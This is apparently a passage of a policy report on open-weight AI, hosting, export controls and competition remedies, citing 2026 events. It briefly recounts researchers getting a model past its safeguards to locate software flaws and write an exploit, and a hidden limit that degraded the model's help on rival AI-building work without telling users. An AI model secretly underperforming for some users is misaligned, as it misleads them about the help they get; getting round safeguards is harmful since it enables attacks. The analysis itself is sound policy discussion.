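Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, were the first to sign the letter of 24 July 2026 defending open weights. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* goes too far in saying that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says that Microsoft had shepherded the letter.

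Many signatories would make money from free models:

- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and widespread use of open weights would make them less dependent on a few very large buyers.
- Amazon, CoreWeave and other cloud companies rent out the servers. Together AI and Fireworks AI have built businesses on hosting open models.
- Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst invest in startups that can build on cheap models.

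OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter. It opposed "premature restrictions", which does not rule out later ones, and accepted targeted legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI could therefore sign it and keep complaining about distillation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, although Amodei had publicly agreed with much of the argument. What OpenAI and Anthropic want may differ less than the list of signatories suggests.

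| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed late |
| Google | Opposed | Signed late |
| Meta | Opposed | Signed at the start |
| xAI (part of SpaceX by 2026) | Musk in favour | SpaceX signed |
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after amendments | Did not sign |

The opponents of SB 1047 won, so their methods deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway had no more invested in AI than many others, and the blog could not explain why he cared so much. It also mentions that members of Congress cited an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose startup Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Neither connection shows that money decided the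 veto, or that Li would have thought differently without the investment.

It is better to judge an interested party by whether its predictions come true. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models still overtook American ones, at least in Hugging Face downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Something other than SB 1047 was therefore holding American open models back, though the bill might still have done harm.

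### Meta's changing release policy

Part of the explanation is that Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, changed course. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the release of Llama 3.1. He gave two business reasons for open models, both of which could change. He argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them, and that open models would keep it from depending on a competitor's closed system.

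In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that it still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark, and quoted Zuckerberg's aim of offering strong models "at very low cost". Meta signed the open-weights letter two weeks later, while its own best model was closed.

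On 10 August Meta changed direction again. It published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open those of the more advanced Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also urged Washington to support American open models, which would include Meta's (Fortune, 2026).

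Muse Glimmer's weights are public, but the status of Muse Spark's is less clear. LLM Reference, a non-authoritative model directory, still listed the weights of version 1.2 as unreleased on 25 August. By late August Meta was offering a newer version through its API, and its *Muse Spark 1.3* page didn't indicate that anyone could download it. If Meta eventually publishes 1.2's weights while selling a better model, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS, an API-only mandate confined to the very best models would do little harm to its business. The mandate would harm Meta much more if the company released the weights of its best model.

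## Who gets access when a few companies host the models

If nobody may publish the weights of a frontier model, everyone who wants to use it has to go through its host. The host can then choose its customers, and so can a government that can give the host orders. In 2026, Anthropic gave about 200 organisations access to a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. In June of that year, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the company to withdraw two newer models from every customer worldwide in a single evening. The leading companies have also used their position as hosts against one another, which is more directly relevant to entrenchment.

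### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept it off general sale and shared it for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the first eleven outside organisations to get access: Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (cloud); CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (security); Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco (devices, chips or network equipment); JPMorganChase (banking); and the Linux Foundation (open-source software). More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost.

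On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water or healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. The first group had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need tools this strong.

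The selection makes sense as a way to protect the public, because repairing the most widely used code first helps the most people. It also favours large companies, since they write the code that 100 million people depend on. A small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike had no comparable tool. Whether members won any business as a result is unknown, but restricted hosting could entrench leading companies in the industries that use AI as well as the AI developers, a risk that critics of a mandate rarely mention.

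The restricted tier has continued beyond the preview. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that spot risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

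Researchers at Amazon, which also hosts Anthropic's models, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national, even one working for Anthropic in the United States, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

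| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organisations that the government had approved | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about others | The public |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt their new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

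The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use, which suggests that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce what standards and evidence it had used and what would restore access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require written findings for emergency orders.

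In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", named in an annex, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for testing.

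Supporters of hosted access see the episode as evidence that containment works. Anthropic withdrew a model within hours of receiving an order, cutting off a customer base it put at hundreds of millions of people. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and every user got the repaired version at once. Nobody could withdraw or repair a model for every user once people had downloaded its weights. But the shutdown may have averted little danger. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have done the same thing during the weeks-long shutdown with a model that the order did not cover.

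Customers had reason to see the same events as a warning. Even American companies with no foreign staff, which the letter did not target, lost access to the models on a Friday evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to trace every internal tool and automated workflow that might call the models. Companies with their own copies of the weights could have kept using them. Hosted customers could still switch to Opus 4.8, which limited the damage. But even after Fable 5 came back, its new classifier interrupted ordinary coding work more often.

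The approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 about five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. That head start was short, and other companies should worry more that they could not find out how to get on the approved list.

In the short run the controls hurt an incumbent. Anthropic could not sell its best model for nearly three weeks, while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs. Reddie points out that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. Hosting therefore exposes a developer to orders that its open competitors can avoid, and an API-only mandate would expose every developer to such orders. Established companies would probably cope best. Anthropic had other models to sell and could offer the government dedicated staff and computing power, whereas a startup with one model might have run out of money.

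Officials may use this power again. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls the order the first of its kind and predicts that such interventions will become more frequent. Mayer Brown notes that on the day of the Mythos exemption, a second developer announced it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

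### How hosts treat their rivals

The companies' standard contracts already restrict competitors. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers, with limited exceptions, from using a model's output to develop competing models. Anthropic's clause is broader because it also covers products. Read literally, it could bar a startup from running its coding assistant on Claude, since Anthropic also sells a coding assistant.

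Both companies have cut off rivals, or customers that rivals were buying:

- In June 2025, Anthropic cut the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power.
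- That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it was doing standard benchmarking and safety work, according to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*.
- In January 2026, Anthropic stopped staff at xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* links the decision to the same contract terms.
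- After SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026. Thurrott's *The feud continues. OpenAI to end model access to Cursor* quotes its explanation that Elon Musk's companies had a record of breaking contracts, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

Large laboratories kept releasing models after losing access to a competitor's. OpenAI launched GPT-5 within a week of losing Claude, and xAI later released Grok 4.5. The cut-offs matter more to companies that build on other companies' models. Anthropic restricted Windsurf, an independent customer, because of an OpenAI takeover that was never completed. Developers using Cursor can still connect to OpenAI with their own accounts, but IDC (2026), a market research firm, concludes that the withdrawal turns access to models into "a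 competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's rival product.

All of this happened without a mandate, when Cursor could also train its own model from the weights of Kimi K2.5. Under a mandate, application builders would not have that fallback for newer frontier models, so a threat to cut them off would be more serious.

A host can also leave a rival's account open but limit what the model will do. The secret policy that Konwinski criticised applied to Fable 5. At the launch in June, Anthropic disclosed in the model's safety document that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training pipelines or AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reprinted the passage. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back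 covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and agreed to stop hiding the restriction, but kept it in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the model would now visibly hand such requests to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The company defended the restriction by citing its ban on building competing systems and the need to stop foreign adversaries from improving their chips.

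Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives another reason. The company fears helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the document, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model this way, even if some of them are commercial. But the restriction is broader than the safety reason, because it covers everyone outside the company, including a rival whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, also objected that Anthropic could still use its best model to advance the frontier while weakening it for others who tried, so the gap between them would grow. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory give up using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. This would slow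 the leader without holding back its challengers, but it would also help the careless developers that Anthropic says it is worried about.

### Borrowing from the law of railways and telephones

Regulators have dealt before with suppliers that compete with their own customers. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, draw on that history in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that much of the AI industry, from chips and cloud computing to models, is concentrated enough to justify the kinds of measures governments have applied to railways, telephone networks and other utilities. These include duties to treat customers equally, limits on a supplier's other businesses, and publicly owned alternatives.

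Separating model hosting from the businesses that sell products built on the models would be the most far-reaching remedy. If OpenAI could not sell both a hosted model and a coding tool, it could not benefit Codex by cutting off Cursor. It would still have had a motive in that dispute, since SpaceX also trains competing models. Separation would reduce safety little, because the host would keep the same controls, but it would break up products that companies design together with their models. Milder rules are meant to keep dangerous weights off the internet while leaving room for competitors.

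### Licensing the weights to several hosts

A law could allow or require developers to share their weights confidentially with approved hosting companies while still forbidding public release. Each host would have to meet security standards, monitor customers and obey shutdown orders. This would address the concern that an API-only mandate would remove price competition. It would also make entry cheaper, because a new laboratory could reach customers through established hosts without building its own data centres.

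Mythos Preview shows why adding hosts is not enough to lower prices. Members could use it through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic announced a single price for all four. Suppose that running a model costs $3 per million tokens and its developer charges $15. If the developer licenses five hosts for a fee of $12 per million tokens, each host would lose money by charging less than $15. If a regulator caps the fee at $4, competition could bring the price down to about $7. But the regulator would need to know what fee would still make it worthwhile to train the next model.

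Having more hosts increases the risk of theft. If each of five hosts independently had a 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 5 percent. In an emergency, officials would also have to reach five companies, which is harder than reaching one but far easier than recalling public downloads. Shevlane's shared platform would leave fewer places to guard by putting many developers' models on one system, but its operator would need oversight.

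### Equal terms for competitors

The pricing clause that Wiener deleted from SB 1047 in August 2024 was a rule of this kind. An updated version could require a host to serve any customer that meets published security conditions, explain any refusal in writing, and allow a quick appeal to an independent body. It would probably need a new statute, because American antitrust law leaves companies largely free to refuse to deal with rivals, as the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

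Equal terms answer the critics' concern that customers depend on their supplier, at least when the risk is losing access. Under such terms, Windsurf could have appealed on the ground that it had broken no rule. The terms would not let customers freeze a version or run it privately, and they would not lower a price that was equally high for everyone.

The safety exception is hard to define. A host must be able to refuse a customer who seems to be planning an attack, and it cannot always reveal its evidence. But Anthropic also describes its limits on rival developers as a safety measure, and OpenAI justified the Cursor decision by past breaches of contract. A loose exception would let hosts keep doing nearly everything they now do to competitors. Tightening it would make them serve some dangerous customers while appeals are pending. One workable test is whether a host's condition depends on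 what the customer does or on whom it competes with. A host could then require any developer using its model for frontier research to meet a safety standard, but would have to serve a rival that met it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether equal terms cover distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Allowing it would help rivals catch up cheaply but would also spread dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could set different rules for an American startup and a laboratory working for a foreign army, if the host could tell them apart.

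### A right of access for researchers

Anthropic already admits some outsiders on its own terms. Besides the levels of access for security professionals, it has announced a trusted programme for vetted biologists with beneficial projects. Under a guaranteed right of access, a university or public agency would decide who qualifies, and the developer could not exclude its critics. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes this approach, and national regulators vet the researchers who seek data from very large online platforms.

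This would do little for prices or new competitors, but governments would depend less on closed developers for expertise when they write thresholds and tests. It would also address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about who can do safety research. Researchers could run many tests of dangerous abilities through an API with the safeguards off, but to study how a model works internally, or how easily someone could retrain it, they would need the weights or a secure room in which to use them.

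Each additional user could cause a leak, and the Discord group's entry into Mythos shows that limiting access to a few users doesn't guarantee security. Researchers could work on the host's machines under supervision, which would protect the weights but let the host see what its critics are studying.

### Holds that expire

A law could let officials delay open release for a fixed period instead of banning it permanently. The developer could publish after the deadline unless the government had shown a continuing danger. The June controls did not work this way, and members of Congress had to ask what would restore access. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders come closer, because the Commerce Secretary could renew one only with new findings.

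An expiring hold would not permanently remove low-cost competition at the top of the market, as some fear a mandate would, but the delay would still do harm in a field that moves this fast. If an open model would normally appear three months after its closed equivalent, a 90-day hold that starts when the model is ready would double the gap to six months. Two renewals would extend the gap to about a year, by which time few customers doing demanding work would want the model. Lawmakers could limit the number of renewals, or start the hold when the developer first gives the government a copy to test, so that part of the delay overlaps with training and preparation.

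Once a hold on releasing a model's weights lapses and they are published, they cannot be recalled. Defences against an engineered virus take far longer to develop than software fixes, so a law might set holds of different lengths for different dangers, with long ones only where a test finds a specific biological capability.

### Thresholds that follow the open frontier

Lambert worried that open models would fall further behind each year under a fixed ceiling. A moving threshold would restrict only models that are meaningfully more dangerous than the best one already available for download. Developers could keep competing up to that level, and application builders would not lose the improvements they rely on.

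Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5 by pointing out that weaker models could find the same flaws. It has also proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale's first criterion is how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools. An open developer could use the same comparison to defend publication. Moonshot already makes a version of this comparison for its own models, but against the best closed ones. The FRONTIER Act lets regulators raise its thresholds but does not tie them to what is available.

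The safety risk accumulates across releases. Suppose the best open model scores 35 percent on a hacking test, and the law allows each new release to exceed the last by 10 points. After five releases, the best open model could score 85 percent, making it a much more capable tool for attackers even though each release added little. The rule would limit how quickly open models become dangerous but set no maximum level of capability.

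Each new Chinese model would also raise an American threshold. This is defensible, because withholding the weights of equivalent American models would then achieve little, but it would leave the decision to Chinese developers such as Moonshot instead of American officials. Officials could add a fixed ceiling for the most dangerous biological capabilities and let the threshold move below it.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

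The most developed recent proposal starts from the leading laboratories' wish to coordinate. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and suggested that the government grant a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what customers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

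*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law so that laboratories could cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. In return, each laboratory that used it would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The brief argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

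The trade addresses more of the entrenchment argument than the other remedies do. Several hosts could sell access to each released model, newcomers could build on it, and customers could keep their copies. The trade conflicts with a strict API-only mandate, so Congress would have to choose one or the other, or exempt models that pass the evaluations. Release is permanent, and the safety risk it creates depends on how well the evaluators anticipate what people will add by fine-tuning.

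The safe harbour's incentives may be weak. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work, and a laboratory that thinks it can already cooperate legally has little reason to make concessions in return for protection. The subscribers' lawsuit makes protection more valuable. But protection could also harm competition, since companies allowed to discuss slowing down could delay better products for commercial reasons. The safe harbour would have to exclude agreements on prices, customers and release dates, which is awkward when the safety measure under discussion is a slower release.

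The schedule also lets the leading laboratories control the alternatives to their own products. A laboratory might meet its commitment by releasing a model a year behind its best one, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model in 93 days. Such a release would help government contractors and others who cannot use Chinese models for routine work. It would put little pressure on frontier prices, and it could take customers from smaller American developers that make their money selling services around their own open models. To restrain the leaders, the agreement would have to specify how far behind the frontier a released model may be.
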